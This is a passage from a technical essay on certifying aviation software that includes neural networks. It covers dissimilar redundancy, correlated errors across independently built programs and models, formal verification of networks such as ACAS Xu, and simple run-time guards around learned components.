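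The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, the ELACs involved in the JetBlue incident and the spoiler elevator computers (SECs). The two types are built by different manufacturers and use different processors. Each computer has a command channel, which calculates what the control surfaces should do, and a monitoring channel, which does its own calculation and compares the results. The two channels run different programs, so the two types of computer use four programs in all. If the channels' results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over; any one computer can fly the aircraft.

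This arrangement has worked at least once. During the A320's first 1.5 million flight hours, the air conditioning failed on one aircraft and both its ELACs stopped working, because they came from a batch with a component that couldn't tolerate the heat. The SECs took over. If the backups had been two more ELACs from the same batch, they might have failed too.

The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three lanes that do the same calculation. The three lanes use different processors, made by Intel, Motorola and AMD, and each needs its own compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The system takes the median of the computers' outputs, so one extreme value has no effect. The most serious failures may occur at a rate of no more than 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a tenth of the usual limit.

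Boeing got much less diversity from its programmers than from its processors. Separate teams wrote the software for each lane, but all in Ada. On the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's system, separate teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that Boeing thought their independence could not be restored. The 777 is therefore well protected against a flaw in one processor or compiler, but less so against a mistake that several programmers might make.

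Neither design offers much protection against a bad requirement. If three teams had each implemented the rule that the wheels must be turning, all three programs would have blocked reverse thrust at Warsaw, so voting among them would not have caught the error.

Airbus didn't use dissimilarity to justify relaxing its software standards, and neither company claimed that it reduced failures by a particular amount. DO-178C similarly states that developers usually can't measure how dissimilar two programs are, so dissimilarity is normally an extra precaution on top of the other evidence.

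### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some computer scientists hoped to build reliable software from fairly unreliable programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. If the versions failed independently, a majority would fail together much less often than any single version. One idea was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

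*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this idea. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

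The programs were good. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Based on the paper's statistics, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed. Version 20, written in California, failed on all 323 inputs that caused version 8, written in Virginia, to fail.

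The students made some of the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and no chance of failing on an easy one. Each version then fails on 1 input in 10,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on 1 in 100 million. Instead, both fail on 10% of 10% of the hard inputs, which is 1 in 100,000 of all inputs and a thousand times the rate under independence. This can happen without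 any contact between the programmers if they find the same things difficult. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment. They said the programming process was casual, the acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The critics had also counted identical faults, but a voter fails when versions fail on the same input, which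 two quite different faults can cause. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) went on to study how this happens in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

The reply to the complaint about diversity is particularly strong. The critics' main experiment used a 64-page specification that dictated algorithms and even which intermediate values to compute. Knight and Leveson had given their students only the requirements, to leave them as free as possible.

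The critics had a better point when they objected that Knight and Leveson counted the system as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson reply that a system which produces no answer has still failed. That is true of a computer that must keep an aircraft in the air, but for some functions it is enough to know that something is wrong. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if they disagreed, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Such a pair is dangerous only when both programs make much the same mistake.

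For a larger study, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics had 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Voting still helped in both studies. In the original experiment, the average failure rate fell 17-fold, from 7 in 10,000 for one version to 4 in 100,000 for three. In the NASA study, it fell 30-fold. If the versions in the original experiment had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one in a million, roughly 40 times lower than the observed rate.

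Ashmore and colleagues fairly caution that students or hobbyists wrote the programs in all the best-known studies, and that nobody has repeated those studies with software from a rigorous aviation process. They also cite a 2006 analysis of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website, which found that extra versions help less as the versions become more reliable. If the same is true of flight software, extra versions would help least in the systems with the strictest reliability requirements.

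### Do neural networks fail on the same inputs?

Cost was always a practical objection to N-version programming, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started to experiment with them again. A developer can also train five neural networks to detect runways almost as easily as one, and combine them into an ensemble.

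The members of an ensemble are likely to share mistakes because they often learn from the same images with the same labels. Even when developers collect the data separately, worn runway paint will probably be rare in every collection, and a runway in heavy glare is hard for any camera to capture clearly.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, measured the correlation between the errors of different image classifiers. They trained neural networks on small pictures of handwritten characters and everyday objects, and made the networks progressively more different by varying their training data, architecture and starting weights. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the networks always fail on the same images. Even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.6.

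The simple pictures are a long way from a real runway, but there is much more evidence about language models, and it points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

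9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member (72.0% against 71.8%). Some sentences are ambiguous, so Kohli checked whether item difficulty explained the panel's shortfall and found that it accounted for at most about a third.

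Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs of models that judged whether statements were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts.

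The most worrying result for aviation-style redundancy is that better models seem to make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. Its preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to reverse the trend.

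Part of this trend could be an artefact. If the answer key contains a mistake, two excellent models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer, and such cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve. Mislabelled images would have the same effect in a test of runway detectors. Still, a redundant design would need errors to become more independent as networks get better, and it would be rash to assume that they do.

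### From a correlation to a failure rate

Gorbett and colleagues give the standard formula for how often two components fail together. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the probability that both components fail if their failures are independent. When both have the same small failure probability p, the second term is almost exactly ρp. The correlation ρ is then roughly the chance that one component fails given that the other has, and it has the same role as the 1% shared cause in the voting example.

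Suppose an aircraft lands using two networks and is in danger only if both give a wrong position. Each does so in 1 landing in 20,000, so p = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Testers could support that figure with 60,000 landings without a failure. If the two networks fail independently, both are wrong in 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ of landings. With one landing every 2.5 flight hours, that is 10⁻⁹ per hour, exactly the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The table shows how this figure changes with the correlations researchers have measured.

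| Error correlation | Where the figure comes from | Both wrong, per flight hour | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 0.01 | Hypothetical | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 200 |
| 0.22 | Versions 3 and 20 in Knight and Leveson | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,400 |
| 0.26 | Language models from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,200 |
| 0.39 | Nine language models (Kohli) | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7,800 |
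| 0.60 | Image classifiers (Gottschalk and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,000 |
| 1 | One network alone | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |

If the two networks' failures have a correlation of 0.6, adding the second network makes the system only 1.7 times safer than one network alone, compared with 20,000 times safer if the failures were independent.

These figures hold only if a correlation measured at high error rates also applies to rare errors, and nobody knows whether it does. The classifiers and language models were wrong far more often than once in 20,000 tries. The correlation might fall when only unusual errors remain, or it might rise because those errors come from the hardest scenes. The table also counts two wrong positions as equally dangerous whether or not they agree. If the networks put the runway in clearly different places, the system could detect the disagreement and tell the crew to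 abandon the approach, so a real pair would do somewhat better than the table shows.

Measuring the correlation directly is no easier than testing the whole system. To confirm that the pair meets the limit, testers would have to show that the networks are wrong together in no more than 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ of landings, which would take 1.2 billion landings without a joint failure. A shorter test can be misleading. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁵. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, about 300 times too low.

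A vote among three networks is harder still to analyse, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three fail. If each pair in the example had a correlation of 0.6, the vote could be wrong in between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ of landings. The upper figure is worse than one network alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar effect in a pool of 67 language models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted. That factor is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but whatever its true size, no method of choosing among the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong.

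### Buying independence

Developers can train networks to make different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues did this by penalizing errors that coincided, which brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. The loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of lower correlation. When failures are rare, the probability that both networks fail is roughly ρ√(p₁p₂), where ρ is the correlation between their failures and p₁ and p₂ are their failure rates. If the second network fails four times as often as the first, the correlation has to be half as large to match the joint failure probability of two networks that both fail at the first one's rate.

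A cheaper option is to give the same network slightly different inputs, for example from two cameras at different points on the aircraft. Ashmore and colleagues call this data diversity. It may suit neural networks quite well, since a change too small to see can reverse a network's answer, and the two cameras never take exactly the same picture. But worn paint and low sun affect both cameras' images, so data diversity would mostly remove the isolated mistakes that simple filtering over time already handles.

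Different kinds of sensor should help more. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing each network a different flat view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more than changing the data or architecture did, but not enough to justify treating the networks as independent. Real sensors can differ far more than two views of a digit. Glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect a radar, which supplies its own signal. But thick fog can blind both a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, because both depend on light.

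How engineers combine the sensors also matters. Many self-driving cars merge the measurements from all their sensors before identifying what is around them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that can make this method fail. If a camera's mounting shifts slightly, its measurements no longer line up with the others, yet every sensor still appears to be working. Frozen or delayed images can also corrupt the data before the car merges it.

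The alternative is to use separate sensing subsystems that can each operate the car alone, which *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes from sensors that merely cover the same area. Separate subsystems are easier to test because engineers can count each one's failures on its own. They also cost more, because each must be good enough without the other's sensors and the vehicle has to carry both sets of equipment.

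Engineers can look for weaknesses by comparing the channels. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a way to record each object on which a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree, and to explain the disagreement by the object's attributes. This can reveal what one detector misses, but not what both miss, because a shared miss produces no disagreement. Redundancy works only if shared misses are rare.

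Even very different sensors would need a lot of testing. If a camera channel and a radar channel had an error correlation of only 0.01, each would have to fail in fewer than 1 in 4 million landings for the pair to meet the catastrophic limit. Showing that for one channel would take 12 million landings without a failure, or about four months of landings by all the world's airlines. That is far fewer than 1.2 billion, but still far beyond any test programme.

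A conventional component may be the most promising partner for a learned one. A program that calculates the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation has no training images, so it can't learn to rely on the approach lights as a network can. The two could still share a source of error. LARD 2.0 found faulty public runway coordinates. If the network learned from coordinates like these and the navigation program used them too, both would guide the aircraft to the same wrong place.

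A conventional channel also limits what the aircraft can do. If the conventional channel can do the whole job, there is less reason to add a network. If it can do only part of the job, such as checking that the network's answer is plausible, it can monitor the network but can't take over when the network fails. For example, radio landing aids would make an excellent second channel for a camera landing system, but that system would be most useful at airports that don't have them.

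## Can mathematical proof take the place of testing?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody would think to test. A test checks only one input at a time. Ricky Butler, whose 1993 paper with Finelli calculated how long testing would take, had already recommended proof as an alternative. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler (1991) consider a system of five voting computers whose probability of failure must be no more than 10⁻⁹. To support that figure by testing, engineers would have to show that the system survives at least 99.9998% of single faults. They would need to inject more than a million faults, which would take about 1.9 years at one a minute. A proof that no single fault can make the system fail would make this experiment unnecessary.

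Engineers can now prove properties of neural networks too, but the ones they can state and prove usually fall well short of what would make a flight safe.

### A proof about two neurons

The two-neuron network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline passed its tests with full coverage but was badly wrong. Its neurons calculate the totals 3x − 20 and −x from the offset x in metres, and the network adds their outputs. An attempt to prove that the network's answer is within 1 metre of the true distance, |x|, for every offset from −20 to 20 would have exposed the mistake.

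A ReLU neuron is either active or inactive (outputting zero), and in each state its output is a straight-line function of its input. Two neurons have four combinations of states, so a verifier can check them all.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Offsets where this happens | Network's output | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | None | – | – |
| Active | Inactive | 6.67 to 20 | 3x − 20 | 20 m |
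| Inactive | Active | −20 to 0 | −x | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 m |

In each row the error is largest at one end of the range, so checking the two ends covers the infinitely many offsets between them. The requirement fails in two rows, and a verification tool would report an offset such as 20 as a counterexample. If retraining changes the first neuron's total to x, the error is zero in every row. The same few calculations then prove that the network is right at every offset from −20 to 20.

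Another method is to calculate the range of values that each neuron can produce. In the corrected network, each neuron outputs something between 0 and 20, so their sum is between 0 and 40. The real maximum is 20. The estimate is too high because it allows both neurons to output 20 at once, which no single offset can cause. An upper bound calculated this way is never below the real maximum, but it may be too far above it to be useful. If the requirement is that the output never exceeds 25, a bound of 40 neither proves it nor gives a counterexample.

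The tool can then split the range of offsets in half and try again. For offsets from 0 to 20, the second neuron's total is never positive, so it outputs zero and the sum is at most 20. The same argument works for the other half, which completes the proof. The best current tools use this combination, called branch and bound, on networks with thousands or millions of parameters.

Checking every combination of neuron states quickly becomes impossible, because each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. Bounds help by showing that many neurons can only be in one state for the inputs in question. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, one of a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof turns any logic puzzle of a standard type into a network, so a verifier that was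 fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. A tool that is quick on most networks can therefore be too slow to be useful on others.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for these methods comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for an aircraft: according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together these take up less than 3 megabytes. (A hybrid design also keeps a small table of the situations that the network gets wrong.)

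Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, in radians from straight ahead
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

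Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. The third, φ₃, says that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, whenever

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then

score(COC) > min{score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)}.

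The Reluplex tool searches for an input that breaks the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets a neuron's output differ from the value its input should produce, then corrects the mismatch. Only after five corrections to the same neuron does it split the search to consider the neuron's two cases separately. Once the tool had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds were often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

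Reluplex proved φ₃ for all 42 networks that the property covers, in just under eight hours. Over all ten properties, Katz and colleagues checked 171 pairs of a network and a property. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. Thirty-five of the counterexamples concerned a single property, about how the networks score "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and slow. Even then, the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The team later decided that this was acceptable, so the property was wrong in those cases. In the last counterexample, a network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. This was a real mistake, and there had already been signs of it in simulations.

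### Near-collisions that satisfy the properties

φ₃ sounds like protection against head-on collisions, but it offers almost none. At the speeds it specifies, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If they are at the same height, they will pass within about 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. The property is still worth proving, because a network that called this situation clear of conflict would be badly broken. But avoiding the collision depends on the advice that the network gave many seconds earlier.

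Closed-loop analysis studies the network and the aircraft's motion together, because each advisory changes where the aircraft will be a second later, which changes the inputs for the next advisory. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that no sequence of advisories would lead to a near mid-air collision. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

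They worked backward from the collisions:

1. Divide all the possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to position, heading, speed and previous advisory.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network there to see whether it would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. Discard the positions where it wouldn't.
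4. Repeat until no positions are left, which proves that group impossible, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, a normal encounter can end in a near-collision.

The method rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid, which leaves a finite number of combinations to check. A verifier can then run the network on each grid point instead of reasoning about its neurons, so the method works for networks of any size if they have few inputs. The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way.

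The search usually found a near-collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the slower aircraft is already moving out of its path. The network turns the slower aircraft back into the path, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without the collision avoidance system.

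They could prove safety only for part of the operating range. They proved that the version with rounding is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision. Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder.

Random simulation would have found some of these problems but missed their extent. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft started at the same height, and about one in every 14 batches when they started at different heights. Across 150 million simulations at the same height, the fastest aircraft in a near-collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near-collision with an aircraft flying at 882.

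These networks were an early prototype, and the analysis doesn't establish whether the original table has the same flaws. But it shows that proving all ten properties would not have guaranteed a safe system.

### How far the tools reach in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first of the ten properties, while the 2026 winner, on faster hardware, usually took about two seconds per ACAS Xu problem. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems.

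The table shows the winner's results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
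| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The winning tool handled the largest network, VGG-16, without difficulty, partly because some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but they use more complicated functions than ReLU, and their properties let every colour value change slightly. The tools proved no properties on the benchmark whose number of inputs is closest to the runway camera's three million, because all six properties were false.

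The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an unfinished newcomer had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold, while the overall winner could prove only 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had mostly removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

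Rounding also casts doubt on these proofs. Many tools analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the aircraft's computer rounds every result. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they therefore couldn't strictly guarantee its results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code, from single neurons to whole networks, that developers can use to test whether their tools analyse the rounded calculation correctly.

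Closed-loop verification is much less advanced. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a separate competition with four tools and 12 benchmarks, the same 12 as the year before. One benchmark is a vertical version of the collision avoidance problem, with nine networks of 100 neurons each. Another is a cruise control network with five layers of 20 neurons, for which the tools have to prove that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down, with both initial speeds known almost exactly. These are useful results for a small controller, but a flight lasts hours and can start from many more initial conditions.

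### What would a proof about a runway say?

Engineers can specify that a collision avoidance system must keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart, but they can't write a similar requirement for a camera system because nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a runway.

Most proofs about image networks therefore concern local robustness. The verifier starts from an image that a person has labelled and shows that the network gives the same answer for every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a small amount. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces interest in this property to the discovery that even the most accurate networks lack it.

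Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, which sorts small colour pictures into ten categories, gets 83.5% of the test pictures right. For 66% of the pictures, the verifier can also prove that the answer stays right when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design gets only 57% right, and the verifier can prove that the answer stays right for 35%. Networks trained for accuracy alone get well over 90% of such pictures right.

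Robustness is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a slight camera movement may change a pixel at the edge of a white stripe from nearly black to nearly white, which is far outside the limits of the proof. One benchmark in the competition tests camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool proved that the answer stays the same in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. By comparison, an airliner on approach moves about 7 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart.

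Some researchers work around the missing definition by training a second network to generate the images. In another benchmark, this network receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates what a car's camera would see with another vehicle at that distance. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. The combined network has only five inputs, and a verifier can check whether the estimate matches the input distance. The winner proved this for eight of 21 problems and found counterexamples to 12, but the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate.

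### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using proof for AI systems in general. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also establish a limit on the probability of harm, which is closer to what aviation requires.

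Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example. Its world model is a set of equations for how two aircraft move, its specification is the 500-foot separation, and its verifier is the backward search. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody needs to understand how the networks work or agree on what each output should be, because the requirement is about what happens to the aircraft.

The main objection is that a proof holds only for the model. Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft assumes that the intruder flies straight, so it doesn't cover an intruder that turns. Johnson and Butler wrote in 1991 that a proof about a conventional system may rest on false assumptions or incomplete requirements, and that the program that checks it may contain a mistake. Neither a proof nor a simulation can confirm its own assumptions, so someone has to compare the model with reality through measurement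 and testing.

Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. For example, the model could let the intruder turn at any rate up to 3 degrees per second instead of assuming that it flies straight. This is a good answer, but the more a model allows, the fewer systems anyone can prove safe. As Bak and Tran point out, no collision avoidance system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft. Engineers therefore have to rule out some behaviour as too unlikely, and they need data to justify that decision.

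How much this objection matters depends on the system. The equations of flight are well known, and test pilots can check them, so the world model for a flight controller could be very good. The world model for a camera system would have to describe how every runway looks in all kinds of light and weather. The world model for an AI assistant that advises the public would have to predict how people respond to advice, and nobody knows how to write such a model.

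### Letting AI write the code and the proof

Engineers could also use AI to develop an aircraft's software without putting AI in the aircraft. An AI system would write conventional software and a proof that it meets its specification. A proof checker, a fairly small conventional program, would accept or reject the proof. The AI system wouldn't have to be reliable, because its mistakes would lead to rejected proofs rather than accidents.

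AI systems make mistakes with great confidence. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares the evidence that different methods provide. Testing produces counterexamples but can't show that there are no bugs, while formal verification produces proofs that a machine can check but requires a lot of modelling work. The paper lists the weakness of AI agents as making "stuff up". A proof checker compensates for that weakness, and AI could reduce the effort of writing the proofs.

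*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) measured how often general-purpose language models could write code and prove it correct, using 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose built-in prover fills in many of the steps; 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust; and 27% in Lean, where the author normally has to spell out more of the proof. The three sets of problems differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. On the easier task of verification alone in Dafny, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, so today's rates are probably higher.

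Another sign of progress is Vibecheck, the runner-up in the verification competition. Its developers built it in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. But Vibecheck does not come with a proof of its own correctness, so its result is evidence that AI can write sophisticated software, not that the software is free of faults.

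Verified code would fit aviation's existing rules much better than a neural network does, because reviewers can trace it to written requirements. A proof would also be stronger evidence than the tests and coverage measurements that Level A relies on today. Engineers would still have to check what the proof leaves out, such as the compiler, the processor and whether the program finishes on time.

Engineers would also have to get the specification right. Suppose it requires only that the program never allow reverse thrust in the air. A program that never allows reverse thrust at all meets this requirement, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The rule that blocked reverse thrust at Warsaw was precise enough for such a proof, which would have confirmed that the software followed the rule. If AI makes code and proofs easy to produce, engineers could spend more of their time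 on requirements, which is where the fatal mistakes in certified flight software have been.

For ACAS Xu, the original table could serve as the specification. An AI system could look for a compact conventional program and prove that it gives the same advisory as the table for every entry. The runway camera has no such table, so an AI system would have no specification to prove its code against.

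## Can a simple certified system guard a learned one?

Nobody can write the specification needed for a proof about a runway detector, or test the detector for billions of hours. Engineers can instead accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and build a simple system around it that stops its mistakes from harming the aircraft. That system can be conventional software with written requirements and Level A evidence. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component "may still contain surprises", but the design around it keeps them from affecting safety. How well this works depends heavily on what the network is used for.

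### How the guard takes over

Suppose a neural network flies a jet low over hills. The guard consists of a run-time monitor, a switch and a backup controller. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a command, such as lowering the nose.
2. A checking program examines the sensor data that the guard will use. It discards impossible values and compares readings that ought to agree.
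3. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft and calculates whether the backup could still recover from there.
4. If the backup could recover, the switch passes the network's command to the control surfaces.
5. If not, the switch ignores the network and lets the backup fly. Here, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up.
6. When the aircraft is clear of the hills, the monitor may return control to the network.

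The monitor only has to check whether recovery would still be possible after a command. Evaluating whether the command is a good one would be about as hard as flying the aircraft.

A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second, and pulling up at 5g takes about another 130 metres. If the guard needs one second to react and level the wings, it must act at least 230 metres above the ground. At 220 metres a crash is already unavoidable, even though nothing has gone wrong yet that a passenger would notice.

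### From Simplex to F3269

This design grew out of a problem with upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories and military systems whose owners kept outdated software because they were afraid to change it. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote on their outputs didn't help. If one of three computers got a better program, the other two outvoted it. If two got the new program and it had a bug, the system failed.

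Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, lets the programs behave differently as long as each meets the same safety requirements. The test is what happens to the equipment they control. Sha and colleagues divide the equipment's possible states into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and the hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

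Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral thesis Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to Foo's slide summary of the paper, splitting a budget among diverse versions can make a system more or less reliable, and the key is a simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions.

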